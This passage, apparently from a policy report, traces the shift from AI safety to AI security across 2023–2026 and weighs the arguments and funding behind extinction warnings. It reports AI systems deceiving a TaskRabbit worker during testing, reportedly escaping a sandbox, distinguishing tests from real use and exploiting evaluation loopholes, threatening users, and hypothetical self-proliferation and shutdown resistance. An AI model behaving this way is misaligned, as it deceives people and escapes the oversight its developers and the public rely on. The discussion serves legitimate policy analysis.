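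On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Roose put the number of signatories at more than 350. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) names Hinton and Bengio among them, and the heads of three companies building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

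The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* lists extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which can kill millions of people without ending humanity. Someone could therefore sign it because they thought the danger deserved a government's attention, without thinking it likely. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy. Its organisers wrote in the preamble that experts had found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the list of names was meant to show them how many others shared it.

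Because it was brief, the Center for AI Safety's statement was easier to sign than the March letter, which had asked companies to stop work. Critics soon questioned the motives of executives who warned about their own products. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the industry had to deal with malicious use and misinformation as well as the risk of extinction.

### Washington and Bletchley

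On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which created reporting duties for companies building "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples:

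- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against many kinds of target;
- evading human control through deception.

Nine years after Bostrom discussed loss of control as a philosophical problem, an American presidential order listed it alongside weapons and hacking. The order's definition covered what a model could do with its safeguards removed, so a company could not exempt its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

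Those abilities are hard to measure, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical top speed, would take about 12 days to train a model up to the general threshold.

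The companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Biden used the same document to address both weapons and fairness harms, telling agencies to guard against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and healthcare.

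Two days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government had announced beforehand that the summit would focus on two dangers from the most capable, or "frontier", models: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It thought existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation.

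China and the United States both joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", though the word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important".

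Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks, which gives a better idea of the hosts' priorities. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what the chairs of these roundtables reported.

| Roundtable | Subject | From the chair's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse of frontier AI | GPT-4 and its equals make attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated people |
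| 2 | Unpredictable leaps in ability | Developers cannot withdraw an open model if it proves dangerous |
| 3 | Loss of control | Current models pose no existential risk, but nobody can rule it out for future ones |
| 4 | Effects on society | Known systems threaten democracy, human rights and equality |

Three roundtables at Bletchley dealt with dangerous abilities and a fourth with harm to society. The misuse roundtable covered biosecurity and cybersecurity, while the fourth covered ordinary crime, online safety and election disruption. Most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues would soon count in news reports therefore came under harm to society.

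Participants in the fourth roundtable also used the word "existential", but for a threat to democracy and civil rights, not to human survival. Those in the third thought it might be appropriate to restrict or even pause some frontier development, but only if governments could stop others from evading the rules. No such pause followed. Britain created an AI Safety Institute, which it called the world's first, to test advanced models. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by Bengio.

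### Thresholds inside the companies

Before the summit, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to a later statement to the UK Parliament. One of the roundtables discussed a type of policy called "responsible capability scaling". A company that adopts such a policy sets a threshold for a dangerous ability in advance, then tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can no longer rule that out, it must apply safeguards that it chose beforehand. The purpose is to settle the rule before a valuable product is waiting for release.

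Filters and monitoring can stop a customer from getting a model's help with a weapon, but they would not stop a thief who had copied the model's weights, so companies pair them with stronger security.

When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it added tighter security and filters against weapons-related requests as a precaution. The threshold for these protections was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models.

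OpenAI has a comparable rule for hacking. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is rated "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated "High", the level below, and for a "Critical" model it also needs them during development. By December 2026 the company had rated two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical. The British institute supported this rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), because both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The test is therefore evidence of the models' abilities, but it provides little evidence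 about whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a criminal customer.

In both cases a company wrote the rule, ran the first tests and decided what the results meant. The Bletchley participants had recognized this weakness. They called company policies a baseline that could not replace government standards, and they wanted trusted outsiders to supply common tests. They also wanted the policies in place within months. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish such policies. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that many had done so by February 2025.

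### Paris and the new vocabulary

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's order the same day. Three weeks later France held the third summit, in Paris, and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. France announced investments of more than €109 billion. US Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

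About 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration, which dealt with access to AI, jobs and the environment. CSIS judged that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. This is truer of catastrophic risk than of the word "safety", because the signatories still promised to make AI "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Researchers still discussed loss of control at side events, and Bengio's group had published the first International AI Safety Report a week earlier. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

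Neither the United States nor Britain signed. The Americans reportedly disliked the references to diversity, the environment and multilateral rules. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Brookings welcomed the move away from existential risk because it considered other harms more urgent. This view rested partly on a belief that AI was improving more slowly and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which the following year's models made outdated.

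On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other programmes in his department, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination.

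People disagreed about how much had changed. In a ministerial statement on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle said that the new name better matched the priorities the staff had always had. But eWeek pointed out that the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 had been to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told The Independent that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the renamed institute (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Both accounts can be right if the institute's remit covered bias but its staff had done little work on it.

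In Britain, "security" still covered the older worry about losing control of AI. Kyle cited Bengio's report and told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The new name also brought in everyday fraud, while fairness harms went elsewhere.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI and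 resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products. The statement does not mention loss of control.

Testing nonetheless continued. An American task force on AI and national security, set up when the institute was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

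Trump's own order on advanced models came a month later. He had planned to sign it in May but postponed it amid complaints about overregulation. The final order requests that companies give the government 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) differs from Biden's order in most of the ways relevant here.

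| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a published limit on computing power, until officials set better criteria | Those above a secret threshold for cyber abilities, which the head of the National Security Agency applies |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What companies do | They must report training plans, security and test results | They may offer early access |
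| Discrimination | A guiding principle for all agencies | Absent |

Trump's order also bars the use of its section on frontier models to create any compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing "apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security, and warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. However, it also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

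### The autumn of 2026

In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute renewed the broader warning with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The statement had more than 134,000 signatures by 2026, about four times as many as the pause letter.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, also signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By then, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sandbox, a closed testing environment. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts the letter as one of at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023.

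The most widely viewed warning came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first 48 hours. These figures count how often a post appeared on a screen, so they do not measure how many people read it or agreed with it.

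Colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's estimate was a personal judgement, and Axios noted that people in AI laboratories can use such figures to express enormous uncertainty. People outside the laboratories compared his estimate with the risk they would accept from an aircraft.

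Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Lichtenberg found nothing obviously new in Coxon's argument and suggested that it stood out for its reach and timing, as many Americans were already angry about data centres.

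Trump's position changed several times. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. By early November Reuters was quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

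In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, also published a warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argued that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Essays in the journal do not bind the government, but officials read them for guidance.

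On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Three years earlier the Bletchley participants had described existing systems as relatively easy to control. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He indicated that the international principles should come before any British law devoted to AI.

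## The case that growing capability and access justified the turn

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio wrote that he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast to between 5 and 20 years. The new systems thus prompted at least one leading scientist's warnings. Whether they justified those warnings depends on an argument that he and others made over the following months.

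Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, made the general case, and the journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, worked out how developers could test for the dangers. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind, but they also included Avin, from the 2018 report on malicious use, and Marchal, who would soon be counting misuse in the news. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, asked who would be responsible if AI harmed a whole society. Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

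1. General-purpose models gain harmful abilities along with useful ones.
2. Wide access puts those abilities in the hands of the few people who want mass harm.
3. Some harms are permanent, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
4. Safeguards take years to build.
5. Severe risks therefore deserve priority before anyone has observed them.

The last step follows from the other four only if one also holds a particular view about how to act when nobody knows the odds.

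### Useful and harmful abilities

Developers find out what a general-purpose model can do after training it, rather than choosing its abilities one by one. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a company could end up with a model skilled at hacking, deception or weapons design without wanting one. A model that finds faults in a program so that its owner can repair them will also find them for an attacker.

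Developers may also discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could do much better on some problems when prompted to reason in steps, so tests at release would have underestimated it.

Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme" to describe harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the outbreak of a war between states, all of which are far less severe than extinction.

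However, a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge may be weak evidence that a model is dangerous in practice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) favours early regulation, but it cites a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly tracked its general ability. Causing mass harm also takes money, materials, skill and luck, and Shevlane and colleagues concede in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to do it.

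Defenders of the argument reply that tests can also miss dangerous abilities. According to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, an evaluation can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a small change in the setting or some further training may bring the ability out. This problem has become worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. These limits are a good reason to leave a wide margin of safety, although a poor test does not make the danger itself more likely.

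### The few who want mass harm

Part of the argument about access is that a larger group of users is more likely to include someone who would try to cause mass harm, even if the proportion of such people stays the same. Suppose that one user in a million would try to use a powerful model for mass murder, and that users decide independently. The chance that at least one would try is about 0.1% among 1,000 users, 63% among a million, and nearly 100% among 100 million.

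Bengio compares AI with nuclear weapons. Bomb-making material is hard to get, and very few people can operate the weapons, whereas anyone can download a model or send requests to one. He mentions Chaos-GPT, a joke project in which somebody instructed an AI agent to destroy humanity. The agent was far too incompetent to succeed, but Bengio asks what a similar instruction might lead to in five or ten years.

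Most people do not want mass harm, and the misuse reported in the news was mainly for money or influence. Bengio answers that history is full of genocides and ruinous wars, and that a handful of violent or misguided people would be enough to cause mass harm. His examples show that people are capable of terrible things, but most involved governments or large movements, so they are weak evidence of how many individuals would attempt something similar alone with a model's help. The arithmetic above also gives only the chance of an attempt, and experiments are needed to measure how much a model would improve that attempt.

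Access also helps defenders, since the same models can detect new pathogens, trace fraud and repair software. Bengio agrees, and accepts that a large and varied set of safe AI systems would be useful against a dangerous one. But he worries that one developer could suddenly find a method that put its system so far ahead that no others could match it. The people in charge of that system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He therefore wants to restrict access to superhuman systems until their makers can show that they are safe. His argument is weaker if progress is gradual because, as he says himself, people and institutions would then have a chance to adapt.

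### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters and critics of open models agree that publishing weights is irreversible, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also accepts, but they disagree about what to conclude. Irreversibility makes a bad release much worse, but one still has to show that the release is bad. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. Open weights also help outsiders find flaws.

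*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights bring clear benefits, but calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction.

Withholding a model's weights may not keep similar capabilities out of public reach for long. By November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that gap persists, a company that withholds a dangerous model's weights gives others some months to prepare before people can download a similar model.

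Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also fear a permanent loss of control. An AI system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money and, like a computer worm, copy itself across the world's servers. Worms can spread beyond anyone's control, but they are tiny, while a leading AI model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which is easier to find and switch off.

### The time that safeguards take

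In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that spending on training the leading models was tripling every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. If all three trends held, the effective computing power behind the largest models would grow about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5), though the models' abilities would not necessarily grow at the same rate. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and the group asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to it.

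In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio argued that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Later evidence supports him on the slowness of regulation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) examined how well 24 countries had prepared, using information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, almost three years after the Bletchley summit. Technical safeguards were also incomplete. In tests described in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past them about half the time.

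Bengio argues that some measures, such as licensing, audits and tests of dangerous abilities, can be introduced before superhuman AI exists because they do not depend on its exact design. He also notes that the technology already has over 100 million users. He used to think it might be impossible to write good rules for a machine that did not exist, just as aircraft safety would have been hard to work out before the Wright brothers flew.

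Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may get stuck with measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2023 proposal tries to avoid both problems by tying rules to models' abilities, as the companies' own thresholds do. Strict requirements would take effect if models became dangerous and would relax if progress slowed. Developers would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system keeps risk within set limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. This should be easy for a weak model. But the thresholds depend on tests, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss what a model is able to do.

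### Why misuse and loss of control share an agenda

A model that is good at hacking could help a criminal break into a bank, or it could use the same skill to break out of its developer's servers. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous abilities, several of which could be misused by people or used by a model acting on its own. Persuasion could help a fraudster or help a model manipulate its supervisors. "Self-proliferation" means a model could escape, earn money, perhaps through ransomware, and rent computers to run more AI systems. A developer can therefore learn something about both risks by having the same people run a single test of such an ability.

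Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group called ARC Evals tested whether it could proliferate in this way. As part of the test, the group had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

Misuse and loss of control are still different risks. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal, and a developer can respond by refusing requests, monitoring accounts and banning customers. In loss of control, the harmful goal comes from the system's training or from the way someone set it up, and banning customers does not help. A model that did exactly what its user wanted would not threaten that user's control, but it would also help a terrorist. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose a second set of tests for what a model tends to do with its abilities, including whether it resists being shut down and whether it resists malicious users.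 They expect these tests to be the harder part, because a model may behave well in a test and badly when it has a real opportunity.

Bengio combined the two risks in a rough formula. It uses four probabilities, each on the assumption that society makes no relevant changes:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- P<sub>B</sub>: if so, someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic task.
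- P<sub>C</sub>: if so, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P<sub>D</sub>: if either of these happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>). The expression in square brackets is the chance of malicious instruction, misalignment or both, if the two are independent. If P<sub>A</sub> is 50%, P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub> are 20% each, and P<sub>D</sub> is 90%, the risk is 1.8%. If engineers eliminated misalignment, the risk would fall only to 1%, because the malicious user would remain. Better defences that raised P<sub>D</sub> to 99% would instead cut the risk from 1.8% to 0.18%.

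These inputs are invented, and real estimates would be guesses. Bengio suggested asking experts from several fields and averaging their answers. The formula is mainly useful for finding where two people disagree, since someone who trusts existing defences may accept the rest of Bengio's argument.

### Disasters without a malicious user

Both halves of that formula begin with somebody giving an AI an instruction. Critch and Russell thought this left out a good deal. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who start from a failure and work backwards through every way it could happen. They ask whether one group was mainly accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected it to have a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, whether they meant to cause harm, and whether they acted for a state.

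| Who is responsible | Name in *TASRA* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No single group | Diffusion of responsibility | In 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of US shares by over $1 trillion in minutes |
| Creators who expected little impact | "Bigger than expected" | A popular advice chatbot tells stressed users to get some distance, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs |
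| Creators who expected a large impact but little risk | "Worse than expected" | An email assistant wins more approval when it makes users nervous, so people gradually come to distrust one another |
| Creators who foresaw harm and carried on | Willful indifference | A company's software attracts users by causing problems that only the company can solve, and an audit finds no fault |
| Criminals | Criminal weaponization | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
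| Governments | State weaponization | Armed drones kill people on a large scale |

The 2010 crash is the only event in the table that happened. None of the creators in the first four rows wants to hurt anyone, so these cases illustrate how catastrophe could occur without a terrorist or a rebellious machine.

Their longest story, "The Production Web", ends with humanity in danger of extinction. Companies adopt AI assistants for managers, then find that the assistants can do most of the managers' work. Fully automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others copy them or fail. Automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other. Goods are cheap and most people live better, but auditors can no longer follow what the firms are doing. By the time people realise that the firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend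 on the firms for basic needs and cannot easily stop them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues similarly say that AI systems would not have to plot for influence if people handed it over.

For this to happen, owners, customers and governments would all have to let it continue for years. In 2010 people stepped in and reversed the damage. The story shows that a disaster could happen without anyone intending harm, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

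The categories also classify creators more clearly than users. In another of the stories, a social media company generates hate speech to train a filter, the collection leaks, and people use it as "scientifically proven insults". Critch and Russell class this as "bigger than expected" because the company meant well, even though the harm depends on malicious users. As *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, the classification also does not explicitly deal with the killing of all humans, so it supports concern about societal-scale risk in general better than concern about extinction in particular.

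If the first four rows are plausible, controlling who can use a model will not be enough. Critch and Russell want institutions that monitor how systems from many companies interact, and regulation of algorithms similar to food and drug safety regulation.

### Acting before the evidence exists

In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an AI doomsday encouraged nations to compete over AI and helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It contrasted fearmongering with serious discussion of "actual risks".

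The philosopher Huw Price thought this got risk management backwards. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, who has to prove what depends on which mistake would be worse. Price argued that if wrongly dismissing a danger could kill eight billion people, those who want to dismiss it need an extremely strong case, and that *Nature* had not made one.

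Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make them fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the safety of commercial flights, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The limit is crude because airlines repeat flights every day, and it is unclear whether one "flight" of AI would be a model, a year or the whole technology.

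Challenger's engineers knew the part they were worried about, but nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* is quoted by Casper and colleagues, think estimating the probability of such a risk is meaningless without past data. Price thinks the two cases differ only in degree. He says that risk managers often have to use experts' rough judgements and that doing nothing is also a choice.

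A more troublesome objection is that his principle could justify any precaution, since someone can always invent a disaster large enough to make even a tiny chance of it seem worth preventing. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people should listen to those with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Axios reports that Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Narayanan and Kapoor reject personal estimates like these, so the figures will not persuade anyone who shares their view.

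The principle also gives much stronger grounds for studying a risk than for choosing a response to it. Precautions can do harm too, since stopping a technology could mean that people die of diseases it would have helped to cure. Bengio accepts this trade-off and would rather find a cure for cancer somewhat later than risk everyone's life, though someone with cancer might choose differently.

Casper and colleagues offer a less sweeping answer to people who want evidence first, arguing that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules that produce some. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on severe AI risks, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. But companies hold much of that evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Requiring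 evidence first can also block work on fairness, not just on catastrophe. Casper and colleagues quote an adviser who objected to action on AI discrimination by saying there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were already under way. It added that if the people who signed the extinction statement thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues replied that a distant danger becomes urgent when preparing for it takes long enough. They thought being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and said that addressing present and future harms was "not a question of either/or".

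By November 2026, Qiao and colleagues still judged that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe were poorly understood, while crime, false information and failures in critical systems had already done damage. They recommended responding quickly to the frequent harms. For the irreversible ones, they wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before deployment, set limits in advance, and make sure people could still shut the systems down.

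## The case that advocacy, money and company interests drove the turn

Many critics doubt that better AI models explain why warnings of extinction spread so widely in 2023. Some attribute the spread to a well-funded network of advocates who had been building institutions for years. Others say that AI companies profited from the warnings, or that the warnings reflect an ideology about the distant future. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

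### The network of advocates

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied the advocates in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team wanted to know in 2022 who did AI safety work and started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed members of the community in their own settings.

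They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members were interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four places where the community makes and spreads its ideas:

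- **Online community-building.** Newcomers discuss AI on web forums and get career advice from sites such as 80,000 Hours, which ranks causes by how important, solvable and neglected they are and lists jobs that might help.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will match or surpass people. Someone who expects this within three to five years has little time to wait for more evidence.
- **Research papers.** Many authors post their work on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it.
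- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor chooses a question and pays for good answers, which can draw in people who had not worked on it before.

The study mainly argues that these activities reinforce one another. It opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, joins the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers about safety. Many such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas affect decisions made far outside it.

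A funder's own survey suggests that the recruitment works. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran the survey in 2023, and its 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya, who works on the foundation's team that pays for recruitment and training, describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Sixty percent of respondents named something the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. But the foundation did not survey people who had tried a student group and lost interest, and the results cannot explain why established scientists such as Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

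Some people inside the movement worried about how it recruited. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warned that the recruitment drives of 2022 and 2023 gave organisers an incentive to bring people in with less concern for whether the arguments were solid. Many organisers were not experts in machine learning.

Ahmed and her colleagues aimed to describe one community and did not compare it in depth with others. Their study therefore shows how the ideas spread, but not whether governments would have acted without that community. Ahmed went further in the interview, saying the ideas would not have "catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. But she also called the release of ChatGPT "the main thing that happened", because it alarmed people who had been sceptical. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest.

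### The money

A few donors supplied most of the early money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026, records their giving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* has more recent figures for Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder.

| Period | Donor | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy | $1.2 million | Technical safety | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
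| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $43.2 million | Technical safety, including $30 million for OpenAI | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $81.7 million | Technical safety | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| February–August 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million | Named AI safety grants | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| From January 2024 | Coefficient Giving | over $205 million | Groups "navigating transformative AI" | Transformer |
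| 2025 | One team at Coefficient Giving | over $150 million | Mainly recruitment and training | Asya |

The rows cannot be added because the categories differ and the last two may overlap. Estimates vary a lot even for one donor in one year. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2024 at about $28 million, while *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates its AI safety funding that year at $63.6 million.

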